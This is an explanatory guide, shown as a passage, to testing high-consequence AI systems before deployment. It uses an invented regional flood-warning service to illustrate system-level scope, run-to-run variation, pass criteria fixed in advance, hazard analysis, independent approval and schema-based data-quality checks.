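# Testing High-Consequence AI Systems Before Deployment

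## What testing before deployment covers

Testing before deployment checks whether a system works well enough in the conditions where people will use it, before anyone depends on it. It matters most for high-consequence systems, whose errors can seriously harm people, rights, essential services or finances. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) names healthcare, transport, criminal justice and financial services as fields where organisations increasingly use such systems. Laws use their own definitions, and a system can be high-consequence in the sense used here without meeting any of them.

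Pre-deployment testing covers an AI-enabled system, which Owotogbe and colleagues define as software in which at least one AI component contributes to the software's function. They note that such software also depends on data pipelines, external services and infrastructure. Where lives are at stake, the definition must be slightly broader and include the model, data feeds, software, interfaces, operators and procedures. For example, a forecaster who must approve a warning at three in the morning is part of the system because her tiredness can delay the warning, just as a slow server can.

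In an invented example, a regional flood-warning service has 120 river gauges, each reporting every 15 minutes. A model uses the readings to estimate the chance of flooding within six hours in each of 40 districts. When the chance is high enough, a language model (a program that generates text) drafts a public alert. Two duty forecasters check the drafts, and each forecaster takes 10 minutes to confirm a draft. The service's 20 years of records contain 60 flooded district-days (a district-day is one district on one day).

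### What a test of the model leaves out

A tester would probably begin with the invented service's forecasting model, feeding it old gauge readings and checking whether it gave a high chance of flooding before past floods. That test is necessary, but it doesn't cover the gauges, the radio links, the software that assembles the readings, the wording of the alert, the forecasters, or the residents who have to act.

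Operating records suggest that these other parts fail often. *How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) reviewed the outages of one of Google's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines. Most had little to do with machine learning and more to do with spreading work across many computers. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) classified 156 serious incidents from three months of running language models for customers at Microsoft. About 60% began in the inference engine, the software that loads a model and runs requests through it, mostly as timeouts and exhausted resources. Another 20% came from infrastructure, 16% from faulty model configuration (chiefly wrong or missing message headers), and 4% from operational mistakes. Testing whether the models gave good answers would have caught few of these incidents.

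Logs of this sort record services that stopped or slowed down, so they don't show that the model itself is safe. A model that promptly returns a wrong answer triggers no timeout and never enters the log. In *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), practitioners complained most often about poor output, which they traced to changing data, bad data and unforeseen cases. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) provides similar evidence, classing 19 of 36 AI incidents with verifiable public sources (53%) as silent. Its collection favours incidents with documented harm, so that share is not an estimate for AI systems in general. The logs and these two papers count different kinds of failure, and a tester has to consider both.

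A count of failures also isn't enough to determine how much harm a system does. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole systems, points out that people can contain a failure before it hurts anyone, and that harm can occur without a technical failure. In the invented service, a forecaster might catch a bad draft. Or every component might work, but a resident might read "a 40% chance of flooding" as advice to stay put.

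*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) proposes that a result should support claims only about the level at which it was measured. Practitioners also seem to think that testing the model alone leaves a gap. Owotogbe and colleagues drew 43 requirements for robustness audits from the research literature and put them to 128 practitioners, who added one about external components and supply chains. For the invented flood service, that requirement would cover the contractor who maintains the gauges and the company that hosts the language model.

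### How learned behaviour differs from programmed behaviour

Suppose the invented service had once followed a rule to warn the district if the nearest gauge passed three metres. A tester could read the rule, try one value just below three metres and one just above, and be fairly sure how the service would respond to any other reading. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats AI built from human-written rules as "just software", to which ordinary test methods apply.

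Developers of a machine learning model instead show it many examples, correct its wrong outputs, and let the training process set the numbers inside it. Nobody has written down what the invented model should return for every combination of 120 readings, so testers have no full specification to check it against. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) concludes that only statistical methods can judge such a system, because the system itself draws statistical conclusions from examples. The paper also criticizes current methods because they often give no rule for ending a test, and sometimes none for rejecting a system. Tests therefore need pass criteria, which are measurable results set before the test begins.

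A second difficulty is that a model may behave unexpectedly on inputs that fall between the ones tested. An aircraft's behaviour mostly changes smoothly with speed and altitude, and engineers know from physics to expect an exception near the speed of sound. The Department of Defense warns that for most learned models, no theory predicts where such exceptions occur. A small change in input can produce a sharply different output, and failures may be scattered among ordinary cases instead of occurring at the extremes. Test designs that interpolate between a few well-chosen points therefore tend to make a model look more predictable than it is. The guidebook recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately and deliberately searching for the worst cases.

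Outputs may also vary from one run to the next, partly by design, because a language model usually picks each word with some randomness. A setting called temperature controls how much, and at zero the model always picks the most likely word. Outputs still vary at zero, and Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, explains why. Computers round numbers, so the order of a sum can change its result. If a computer adds 0.1 to an enormous number and then subtracts that number, it gets 0. If it subtracts the enormous number from itself first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of a batch, which depends on traffic, alters the order in which the chip does its sums. Other users' traffic can therefore change a word in one user's answer. The company's engineers sent a single prompt 1,000 times at temperature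 zero and got 80 different texts. After they rewrote the arithmetic to keep its order fixed, all 1,000 matched.

Run-to-run variation can change a model's verdict. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, asked 14 commercial deployments of language models whether documents on blood glucose meters met given requirements. Each deployment received the same 70 prompts five times a day on two consecutive days. Twelve of the 14 changed their verdict on at least one prompt. Two of those twelve changed only between days, so a one-day test would have missed the variation. On Suzuki's own server, an open model gave identical answers to repeated prompts across 700 outputs when the software fixed the order of arithmetic. With that feature off and eight senders submitting prompts at once, the output varied on 58 of the 70 prompts. The experiment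 measured only consistency, and a consistent model can still be wrong. But it does show that variation depends partly on how a model is served, so a test record that gives only the model's name does not identify the system tested.

Performance also depends on data that change over time. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a US National Academies committee report advising the Air Force, says deployed models are certain to meet conditions absent from their training data. In the invented flood service, a new housing estate might send rain into the river faster than the old fields did, and the model's error rate would rise even though the model itself had not changed. Testers call a change over time in the distribution of incoming data "data drift". *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that people change too, sometimes because of the system's outputs.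 For example, residents who have sat through several false alarms may ignore the next alert.

The three-metre rule would also go wrong after the estate was built, but a hydrologist could read the rule and see which assumption had failed. With a learned model, the decline may show only in the results, so someone has to collect them.

### Three sets of data and two kinds of error

Developers of a learned model divide their records into three sets. The model learns from the training data. Developers use the validation data to compare versions during development and to detect overfitting, which occurs when a model learns accidental patterns in its training examples that will not recur. They set the test data aside until the end, so that the final score comes from cases that did not shape the model. The invented service has twenty years of records, but these contain only 60 flooded district-days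 to divide among the three sets.

The word "validation" has a second meaning that causes confusion. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline from the US standards agency, takes its usage from the international quality standard ISO 9000. In that usage, verification means checking whether a system meets its specification, and validation means checking whether it meets the needs of its intended use. The invented service could meet a specification that requires six hours' notice and still fail validation if the care homes by the river need eight hours to move their residents. The outline treats testing as one of several evaluation methods and defines it as a strictly specified, repeatable procedure for measuring a characteristic.

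When a model outputs a probability of flooding, someone must choose the decision threshold, the probability at which the service drafts an alert. An alert with no flood is a false alarm, or false positive, and a flood with no alert is a miss, or false negative. Lowering the threshold tends to catch more floods but raise more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Engineers plot this trade-off as a receiver-operating characteristic curve. Moving the threshold cannot improve both error rates at once; that requires a better model or better data. A vendor's claim that a model catches most floods therefore means little unless the vendor also reports the threshold and the number of false alarms at that threshold.

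Even the full curve describes only how the model performs on recorded cases. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating high-stakes decision support, uses the Epic Sepsis Model as its standard cautionary example. This software scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Evaluation before deployment missed problems that outside researchers documented in 2021, and Epic later revised the model. *RISED* also repeats an older argument from medicine that accuracy does not measure whether using a model will improve care.

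### The kinds of test, in order

ISO/IEC's *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025), an international specification, separates tests of data quality from tests of the model. A high-consequence system needs several more kinds of test, and a sensible order is data, model, simulated operation, public output, degraded modes, and supportability. This order saves effort because a model score based on faulty data has to be thrown away. After a change, the system has to repeat any tests the change may have invalidated. The Air Force traditionally finished checking an aircraft against its technical specification before crews tried it in realistic conditions, but the National Academies committee found that this division doesn't hold for AI, where models are repeatedly retrained.

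Data tests compare incoming data with a schema, a written statement of the expected fields and their types, units, ranges and allowed gaps. If a contractor replaced some gauges in the invented service, the new ones might report water level above the sea instead of above the riverbed. Every reading would still arrive on time and look like a number. Tests of the model on archived readings would miss this fault, since the archive predates the new gauges. According to *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026), the owners of data sources often change the format without notice, and the symptom usually appears several steps away from the cause.

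Even if the data is sound, the model can be poor. It might miss floods in small, steep valleys far more often than on the plain, because few of the floods in its training data happened there. Only a comparison across many recorded cases, broken down by type of district, would reveal this, because a rehearsal of one or two storms includes too few floods to distinguish a weakness from bad luck.

Simulation runs the parts together under conditions that the testers control. In a large storm, many districts of the invented service could cross the threshold within the same hour. Even if the gauges, the model and the drafts all had no defects, the alerts would go out late because they would be queuing for two forecasters. The Department of Defense calls this emergent behaviour, and gives the example of a conversation over a delayed line, where both people talk at once and then both fall silent.

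Tests of public output check the text that residents receive. Even if the forecast behind an alert is correct, the language model might wrongly name a school as a shelter, and a forecaster checking the hydrology could easily miss the mistake. Because drafts vary between runs, testers need to generate the same alert many times.

A degraded mode is a defined way of operating when some component, data feed, link or person is missing. Testers examine it by deliberately removing one of these. Suppose they cut the link to a river gauge and find that the software keeps repeating the last reading, so the forecasters' screen shows a calm river while the water rises. A test with every link working will not find this fault, and neither will a check for gaps in the data if the software fills the gap first.

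Supportability is whether the people who run the service can monitor, diagnose, repair, roll back and staff it. An alarm about the model's falling accuracy might go to the mailbox of an engineer who left last year. The service could pass every other test with that fault, because none of them checks whether anyone receives the alarms. Repair can be slow even for a well-equipped operator. Ranganathan and colleagues report that monitoring at Microsoft detected about 74% of the serious incidents automatically, and that a quarter of incidents took more than about 32 hours to bring under control in April 2025 and more than 49 hours in May. The invented flood model forecasts only six hours ahead, so a fault that took that long to control would outlast the whole forecast period.

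## Setting the scope, the pass criteria and the authority to approve

*Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, contrasts testing a metal rod with auditing a machine learning system. An engineer can test the rod against a rating, such as the load it must carry within a range of temperatures. The requirement comes from the larger structure the rod is part of, so the rod passes or fails for a particular use. According to the essay, an audit of a learned model tries many known kinds of failure but has no standard fixed in advance. Planners therefore have to write the standard themselves.

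### The decision and the operating conditions

Planning starts by defining the decision the system will influence, including who makes it, what they can do and how long they have. In the invented flood service, a duty forecaster decides whether to send one district a public alert up to six hours before a flood. Defining the decision this specifically also makes clear what the tests will not cover. If the region's engineers later want to use the model's output to decide whether to open a sluice gate, that decision has different hazards and needs its own tests.

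Planners who skip this step can end up rewarding the wrong behaviour. The Department of Defense gives the hypothetical example of a chemical-weapon detector whose maker earns a bonus for detecting attacks. The maker penalises missed attacks heavily in training and meets its target, but the device raises so many false alarms that troops can no longer use it. A flood model judged only on how many floods it predicts could fail in the same way, by warning all 40 districts whenever it rained.

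The next step is to state the operating conditions, which are the range of inputs, places, users and circumstances in which the system is meant to work. For an aircraft, these might be ranges of altitude and speed and the permitted weather. Developers of self-driving cars call their version an operational design domain, and *Toward comprehensive risk assessments*, from the security firm Trail of Bits, extends the idea to AI systems in general. The invented flood service might specify river flooding in its 40 districts, with at least 110 of the 120 gauges reporting, no reading older than 30 minutes, and two forecasters on duty. Software can check the gauge conditions every few minutes, which it could not do for a condition like "normal weather".

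A severe storm might knock out 15 gauges, which would put the service outside its operating conditions during the kind of storm the region bought it for. The planners can test the model with fewer gauges and widen the conditions, or arrange a fallback source of warnings. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, suggest adding a safety margin around the expected conditions, but concede that there is no settled method for checking that a set of conditions is right.

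### From hazards to tests

A hazard is a way the system could contribute to harm. Planners should describe each hazard by stating who could be harmed and how, as in "a family stays in a house that floods because no alert came". A description such as "low accuracy" is too vague because it leaves out both.

The planners then list what could cause each hazard. The family might get no alert because a gauge failed, the model gave a low chance of flooding, the draft was waiting for a forecaster, the forecaster rejected it, or the software sent the alert to the next district. Each cause needs its own test. Once the list is finished, the planners can check it for causes without a test, which are gaps in the plan, and for tests that match no hazard, which may be a waste of time.

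An accident can have causes outside the model. The Department of Defense describes an analysis of two failures involving Cruise's self-driving cars. The cars' neural networks could not predict what would happen when a pedestrian stepped in front of another vehicle. The analysis also found other causes: maps that showed the wrong number of lanes, testing that left out parts of the cars' operating environment, and the absence of state standards.

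Teams also tend to assume that someone else is watching for a given cause. *The ML Test Score*, a 2017 rubric from Google by Breck, Cai and colleagues, reports on interviews with 36 of the company's machine learning teams. Several expected the larger service that supplied their data to catch any problems in it. Breck and colleagues point out that a smaller team may need something from the data that the larger team never checks.

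After listing the causes, the planners rank the hazards by severity. In the invented service, a missed flood beside a care home ranks above a false alarm that sends people to a sports hall for the evening. Likelihood matters too, but before testing nobody knows how often a learned model will fail, so ranking by likelihood would mostly be guesswork. The severity ranking determines where testers focus and which failures block release regardless of the other results.

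### Failures where people and software hand over work

Many causes of failure lie where software passes work to a person or a person passes it back. To find them, Larwood and colleagues propose that analysts first draw a diagram of who does what and in which order, marking each handoff between person and software. The analysts then go through a general list of possible failures at each handoff and reword the relevant ones to fit the system. Finally, they trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

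The general list covers how often the software's output is acceptable, whether its errors follow a pattern, and whether the same input always produces the same output. It also covers whether a small change in input causes a large change in output, how the software handles uncertainty, and how it performs near the limits of its operating conditions. The analysts also ask whether the person will use the output as its designer intended, use it in some other way, or ignore it.

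The paper applies this to an imaginary tool that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. The tool was inspired by a real incident in December 2023, when a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to bring an aircraft down sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency. If small changes in the data keep changing the recommended order, a controller may stop reading the recommendations, or may accept one she doesn't understand.

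The invented flood service could have the same trouble. Suppose it drafts an alert when the chance of flooding reaches 40%, and one district's readings over an hour give 39%, 41%, 39% and 41%. The software would create a draft, withdraw it and create it again. After seeing this a few times, a forecaster might start waiting to see whether a draft lasted, and in a real flood residents would get the warning later. Testers can check for this by feeding in readings that hover around the threshold and counting the withdrawn drafts. One fix is to create a draft at 40% but withdraw it only below 30%, which engineers call hysteresis. Larwood and colleagues demonstrate their method only on the imaginary tool, so it is unclear whether it finds more failures than an ordinary review would.

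Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) warn in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that when operators approve almost every recommendation, the system is in effect making the decisions. They want operators' rejections counted and the reasons recorded. Before launch, testers of the flood service could plant faulty drafts in a rehearsal and see how many the forecasters catch.

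### Choosing a comparator and fixing the criteria

A pass criterion needs a comparator, because catching 18 floods out of 20 is less impressive if the old method caught 19. The choice of comparator depends on the question. Comparing the system with the present process shows whether residents would be better or worse off after the change, while comparing it with a simpler rule shows whether the learned model is worth its extra cost and obscurity. Breck and colleagues recommend regular tests against a very simple model, both for this reason and because it helps confirm that the surrounding pipeline works.

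A trained person is the hardest comparator to use, partly because people vary a great deal. The Department of Defense also warns that a requirement like "detects targets as well as humans" is ambiguous, since it could mean the best human or the average one, and could refer to typical performance or to avoiding bad mistakes. The forecasters in the invented service will work with the model, so it is more useful to compare forecasters who have the model with equally experienced forecasters who don't.

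Testers should compare the model with any comparator on the same cases and at the same trade-off between misses and false alarms. Suppose the invented service's old three-metre rule catches 15 of 20 floods and raises 30 false alarms, while the model catches 18 and raises 90. The model might catch more floods only because it issues warnings more readily. If the testers raise its threshold until it also gives 30 false alarms, and it then catches 16 floods, it catches just one more than the old rule.

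A system that beats the comparator may still not be good enough, because the present process could be unacceptable. Breck and colleagues suggest combining a fixed limit with a limit on change, such as an error rate below 5% for a given group of cases and a change of less than 1% from the previous version. The fixed limit catches large drops in quality, and the limit on change catches a new version that is worse than the old one. For the flood service, planners would want a separate limit for the small, steep valleys.

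Planners have to settle all of this before they see any results. If the criterion was 18 floods and the model caught 17, a team with a launch date could easily decide that 17 had always been reasonable. Choosing the measure afterwards is just as unreliable. If a poor model has a 5% chance of passing any one measure by luck, and a team tries ten independent measures, the model has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, chance of passing at least one. Breck and colleagues similarly suggest that engineers may benefit from writing down what they expect of their data before they look at it, so that what they find does not anchor their expectations.

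Sometimes a test shows that the criterion was wrong. The flood team might discover that it had counted alerts as successes even when they went out after the water arrived. The team should correct the criterion, record why, and test again on cases it has not used. It cannot do this often, because the records contain only 60 flooded district-days.

### Four claims about a clean test run

Suppose the invented model catches all 20 flooded district-days that its developers held back for testing. People might describe this result in four ways, and each description needs different evidence.

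To support a claim that no failure was seen, the testers need a record of what they ran and on which version. They also need a grader (a person, rule or model that labels outputs as acceptable or not) that could have recognised a failure. If nobody read the alerts, the absence of reported wording errors is not evidence that the wording was correct.

To support a claim that a system passed its test suite, the record must also show that the planners fixed the tests and criteria beforehand, that every test ran, and that nobody dropped or repeated a test after a bad result. The claim covers only what the suite tested, so a system can pass a suite that contains no night-time storms and still fail in one.

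Residents care most about the claim that the system will behave in use. Passed tests do not establish this without an argument connecting them to live operation. Richard and colleagues explain that test evidence comes from a particular version, in particular conditions, at chosen points and with chosen measures. The argument has to show that each of these corresponds to what will happen in use. The researchers reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that this argument is the weak point in testing AI agents, which choose their own steps and tools. In their view, the documented methods can support claims about a limited task under stated conditions, but not broad claims about how a whole system of agents will behave.

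A narrower claim for the flood service might be that the model misses no more than one flood in ten within its operating conditions. Twenty catches are too few to support even that claim, because a model that misses one in ten would catch 20 in a row about 12% of the time, if the floods were independent. It also helps to know why the model was right. The Department of Defense recommends recording how a system reaches its decisions, because a good outcome reached for a bad reason doesn't reliably predict how the system will perform in other conditions.

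Only a proof could support the claim that the system cannot fail, and a proof covers only what somebody has written down. Engineers can use formal methods, which apply mathematics and logic to software, to show that certain kinds of failure will not occur. For example, they might prove that the flood service's software never sends an alert without a forecaster's confirmation. In 2025 the Department of Defense described the use of formal methods on learned models as still largely a research area. Even a complete proof about the flood model would rest on assumptions about its inputs, and a river that washes away a gauge can make those assumptions false.

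### Checklists from 2017 to 2026

Planners don't have to start from a blank page. The ML Test Score of 2017 lists 28 tests, seven in each of four groups.

| Data | Model | Infrastructure | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A schema records what each input should look like | Someone reviews the model's specification and stores it | Training twice on the same data gives the same model | The team hears about changes in systems it depends on |
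| Every input improves the predictions | Scores in testing track results in live use | Unit tests cover the model's specification | Inputs match the schema in training and live use |
| No input costs more than it is worth | The team has tuned all the training settings | An automatic test runs the whole pipeline | Training and live code compute the same input values |
| Inputs obey the project's rules | The team knows how ageing affects the model | A quality check precedes live use | The model is not too old |
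| The data pipeline has privacy controls | A simpler model is not better | Engineers can follow one example through the model step by step | The model produces no invalid numbers |
| The team can add new inputs quickly | Quality is sufficient on every important subset of the data | A new model runs on a small share of traffic first | Speed and memory use have not worsened |
| Tests cover all the code that creates inputs | The team has checked that the model serves different groups of people well | Operators can return quickly to an earlier model | Predictions on live data have not worsened |

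A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and circulating the results, and a full point if a system runs the test automatically and repeatedly. Each group has a maximum of seven points. The final score is the lowest of the four group totals, so a team cannot raise its score by adding tests where it is already strong. Breck and colleagues chose the lowest total because they consider all four groups important.

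Suppose the invented flood service scores 5 for data, 5 for the model, 6 for infrastructure and 0.5 for monitoring. The average is about 4.1, which is in the rubric's 3 to 5 band, suitable for "mission-critical systems". But the rubric uses the lowest section score, so the actual score is 0.5, and any score up to 1 indicates possible "serious holes in reliability". The lowest score is more useful than the average, which hides the lack of monitoring. In the remaining bands, a score of 0 means the system is more of a research project, 1 to 2 a first pass, 2 to 3 reasonably tested, and above 5 exceptional.

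The scoring has weaknesses. A team that ran all 28 tests by hand would score 3.5, which falls in a band the rubric describes as strong automated testing. Because every test carries the same weight, a team could score 5 while skipping two tests in each group, including the comparison of training and live inputs. Breck and colleagues call that comparison perhaps the most important test of all and found it among the least used. The rubric measures how well a team tests, so a high score cannot replace a list of hazards. It still helps teams find missing tests. None of the 28 tests was in place at more than 80% of the Google teams surveyed, and one team realised only during its interview that it had no way to detect poor predictions confined to a single country.

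The rubric mainly covers models that retrain continuously on labelled examples, such as those that predict clicks on advertisements. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook is broader. It covers operators, the mission and worst-case behaviour, and it includes checking whether a test programme for each requirement is affordable as well as possible in principle. It has no overall score and leaves most guidance on testing generative AI to future editions.

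Guidance from 2026 deals with agents. If the flood service's language model could search for open shelters by itself, testers would need to check where it looked as well as what it wrote. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, set out five questions for an organisation to answer before deployment:

- Does it record the agent's trajectory, meaning each step of reasoning, each use of a tool and each result?
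- Have experts in the field reviewed a sample of trajectories to find the likely failures?
- Has it defined acceptance criteria for correctness, safety and compliance?
- Has it run the complete workflow in a close copy of the live environment, and checked side effects such as changed files and database records?
- Has it decided which actions need human review, and how to undo the agent's work?

Because an agent's behaviour varies between runs, Huo and colleagues advise basing acceptance criteria on the trajectory or the spread of outcomes. They acknowledge that no widely accepted standard exists for deciding when an agent has been tested enough. Practitioners rely on their own judgement, which can leave large gaps. In the open-source agent projects they cite, only about 7–8% of tests covered matters such as security, speed and recovery from faults.

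### Who approves the system

The person who approves a system should be independent of the people who built it. Builders have deadlines to meet and reputations to protect, and even conscientious builders can miss gaps in their own work. Breck and colleagues describe a speech team that was confident its system could not be biased because it handled only "vectors of numbers". When an interviewer asked whether the team had checked performance on African American Vernacular English, the team agreed that there was work to do.

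Military practice already separates testing from approval. The Department of Defense treats accreditation as an official's decision that a model is acceptable for a specific use, with test results as one input. Richard and colleagues note that the people with authority to put a system into service usually sit outside the test organisation, and that they weigh the evidence against need, cost and schedule.

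Independence has a drawback, since an outsider knows less about the system and depends on the builder for information. A vendor may treat its training data and performance history as trade secrets. The Department of Defense therefore advises testers to get involved while the contract is being negotiated, so that the buyer secures the access it will need. An approver also needs the power to request more tests, permit only limited use, or refuse approval.

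Part of the plan for the invented service might look like this:

| Hazard | Test | Pass criterion | Evidence | Approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents get no warning of a flood | Run the model on 20 flooded district-days held back from training | Catches at least 18, with no more false alarms than the three-metre rule | Outputs, model version and threshold | Chief hydrologist of a neighbouring region |
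| The warning comes too late | Simulate a storm in which all 40 districts cross the threshold at once, six hours before flooding | The last alert leaves at least three hours before the flood | Time stamps for every draft and alert | Head of the fire and rescue service |
| An alert names the wrong shelter | Generate 20 drafts for each of 50 forecasts | No draft names a place missing from the approved list | All 1,000 drafts and the grader's labels | Regional emergency planner |
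| A dead gauge makes the river look calm | Cut the link to each gauge in turn | The screen marks the reading as old within 30 minutes | Screen recordings and software logs | Head of the forecasting centre |
| A tired forecaster approves a bad draft | Plant 20 faulty drafts in a rehearsed night shift | Forecasters catch at least 19 | Drafts, decisions and reasons | Regional emergency planner |

None of these approvers works for the model's builder, and each can block the release. Setting a criterion can expose a fault before any test runs, as the second row shows. Two forecasters who each need 10 minutes per draft would take 3 hours 20 minutes to confirm 40 drafts, so the last alert would go out only 2 hours 40 minutes before the flood. The region would have to add staff, shorten the check or combine several districts in one alert.

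An approval also needs an end date. Richard and colleagues point out that evidence about an agent can go out of date even when nobody has changed the software, because the agent's stored memory affects what it does. They propose naming someone to take responsibility for the remaining uncertainty when tests cannot settle a question, and stating when the approval expires. The flood service's approval might last a year, and end sooner if the contractor replaced more than five gauges or the supplier changed the language model.

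## Testing schemas and data quality

The invented flood service's 120 gauges send 11,520 readings a day, far too many for a person to look over, so software has to check them against a schema. For a single reading, the schema might look like this:

| Field | Type | Unit | Allowed values | If absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge number | Whole number | None | 1 to 120 | Reject the reading |
| Time of reading | Date and time | UTC | Not in the future, at most 30 minutes old | Reject the reading |
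| Water level | Decimal number | Metres above the riverbed | 0 to 10 | Record as missing |
| Status | Text | None | "Measured" or "estimated" | Mark as suspect |

The schema gives the unit as metres, but the gauges send only the number, so nothing in a message confirms the unit.

### Checks on single readings

U.S. IOOS's *Manual for Real-Time Quality Control of Stream Flow Observations* (2018), from the US government's ocean observing programme, sets out nine tests for live river data. It starts with the simplest checks, whether a message has arrived and is intact, because the later tests are irrelevant if the transmission failed.

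Next, the software checks that every required field is present and filled in. On 12 June 2025, a policy change containing blank fields spread through Google's cloud systems worldwide within seconds, and the code that read the fields crashed repeatedly. According to the company's report, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, Google had released that code region by region, but the part that failed never ran during the release because only this kind of policy change could trigger it. A test with one blank field would have exposed the fault, which did not involve an AI model.

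A type check rejects a water level of "n/a" but accepts −999, which a gauge might send to signal a fault. A range check rejects −999. U.S. IOOS recommends two ranges, a wide one for what the sensor can physically report and a narrower one based on local knowledge. A reading outside the wide range fails, and one outside only the narrow range is suspect. Software can check units only if the message includes them.

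Duplicates often come from a gauge that resends a reading after its radio link drops. They can also come from the service's own software, for example when it adds up the rain in each district by joining a table of rainfall records to a table of gauges. The total is right in a district with one gauge, but the join counts every rainfall record three times in a district with three gauges. *Pipeline Denotational Design* (2026) describes this kind of error, known as a fan trap, which schema checks, type checks and tests on small data all miss, because a small sample may have only one match per row. The paper proposes a programming method that makes such a join impossible to write. A simpler partial safeguard is to compare the total rainfall before and after the join.

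The service should store a missing level as missing, not as 0, which would mean a dry river. It should judge freshness by when the reading was taken, because a repaired radio link can deliver two hours of old readings at once. A stuck gauge can still pass this check because it sends the same level with a new timestamp each time. U.S. IOOS suggests marking a reading as suspect when three in a row are equal and as failed when five are, though a river in dry weather may stay at the same level for an hour.

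Writing all this down achieves little if the software doesn't enforce it. *Powering An Ecosystem Of Pedagogical AI Agents* (2026) tested the data system behind a group of AI tutors and found that it failed to reject some records with missing fields or wrong data types. Testers of the flood service should send broken readings on purpose and confirm that the software rejects them.

### A gauge that switches from metres to feet

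Suppose a contractor replaces the electronics in one of the invented service's gauges, and the new electronics report feet instead of metres. The river stands at 2.0 metres, so the gauge sends 6.56. This is a number between 0 and 10, so it passes both the type check and the range check. The model then treats the calm river as 6.56 metres deep.

A rate-of-change check compares each reading with the previous one, and here the river seems to have risen 4.56 metres in 15 minutes. U.S. IOOS's *Manual for Real-Time Quality Control of Water Level Data Version 2.1* (2021) reports that some operators set limits for each station, from about 0.02 to 0.50 metres per six minutes. The loosest equals 1.25 metres per 15 minutes. Those limits are for oceans and lakes, and a steep river would need its own, but a 1.25-metre limit would easily catch the switch.

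The check would catch the error only once, though. Fifteen minutes later the gauge might send 6.59, a rise of 0.03, which would pass. The alarm therefore has to stay on until someone clears it, or the software has to keep comparing new readings with the last one it accepted. U.S. IOOS leaves open how to treat the readings after a failure, and warns that the check can't tell which of the two readings is bad. A spike check, which compares each reading with the average of its two neighbours, would flag both the last correct reading and the first wrong one, since each differs from its neighbours' average by 2.28 metres.

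The switch from metres to feet is harder to catch when the river is low, which is probably when a contractor would choose to work on a gauge. At 0.5 metres the gauge now sends 1.64, which looks like a rise of 1.14 metres, and the check raises no alarm. The readings look plausible until the true level passes 3.05 metres. The gauge then sends numbers above 10, the range check rejects them, and the service loses the gauge in the middle of a flood. It would be safer if gauges sent their units and the contractor compared the first reading after any repair with a painted staff in the river.

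### Comparing readings with other data

Some faults can be found only by comparing two fields. For example, a reading marked "measured" might come from a gauge that the maintenance log lists as removed. *PrismaDV* (Chen, Phani and Schelter, 2026) gives a fictitious example in which a travel company's software assumes that every completed booking has an email address. When a completed booking arrives without an address, the program that sends discount emails crashes. A check on the email field alone would have to allow empty addresses, because they are acceptable in other bookings.

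Other faults show only in the distribution of many readings. One way to measure drift is to take each possible value, find its share of the old data and its share of the new data, and report the largest difference between the two:

d = max |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the share of value i in the old data and qᵢ is its share in the new data. Suppose that in the invented service, readings marked "estimated" rise from 2% to 14% and readings marked "measured" fall from 98% to 86%. Both differences are 0.12, so d is 0.12. If the planners had set the alarm threshold at 0.05, the alarm would go off, and someone would have to find out whether the cause was dying batteries, a radio fault or a storm.

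The measure is easy to understand but insensitive to rare values. If one gauge stopped measuring and sent only estimates, the share of estimates across all 120 gauges would rise by less than 0.01. The service should therefore calculate d for each gauge as well as for the whole network. Even when d is large, only a test of the model can show whether the forecasts have got worse.

The last comparison, also in the ML Test Score, is between training data and live data. Suppose the invented service's archive fills each gap with the average of the readings before and after it. The live service can't do this, because the next reading doesn't exist yet, so it repeats the last one. During a fast rise, the filled-in levels would then be lower in the live data than in the training data, even if both met the schema. To find such differences, testers can save the exact inputs the live model received,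 rebuild the inputs for the same hours from the archive, and compare them one by one. This works only if the archive keeps the original readings. U.S. IOOS similarly advises operators to leave the flags they set in real time unchanged, even if later analysis contradicts them.

### Google's data validation system

*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google automated many of these checks. When a new batch of data arrives, the system calculates statistics for each field, such as how often it is missing, which values are most common and how numbers are spread. It then compares these statistics with a schema. The system proposes the schema from an early batch, and engineers correct it and store it alongside their code.

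The comparison produces a report of anomalies, such as a missing field or a new value. An engineer then decides whether the data are wrong or the schema is out of date. If a region adds a 121st gauge, for example, the engineer should change the schema. The system uses the largest-difference measure for drift partly because engineers struggled to choose sensible alarm levels for more abstract statistics.

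The schema also helps test the training code. The system generates random synthetic data that obey the schema and runs the code on them. If the code crashes, it relied on an assumption that isn't in the schema. The flood service's schema, for instance, allows a water level of 0. If the training code took the logarithm of the level, it would fail on a dry river, because 0 has no logarithm. Testing the code on twenty years of archived readings might not expose this bug if the river had never run dry.

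Zinkevich and colleagues report that hundreds of teams at Google used the system on several petabytes of data a day. Over one month, about 6% of the runs on synthetic data failed because the code relied on a wrong assumption or the schema was too loose. Programmers were testing unfinished changes in these runs, so the figure doesn't mean that 6% of Google's working models had such a fault.

### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

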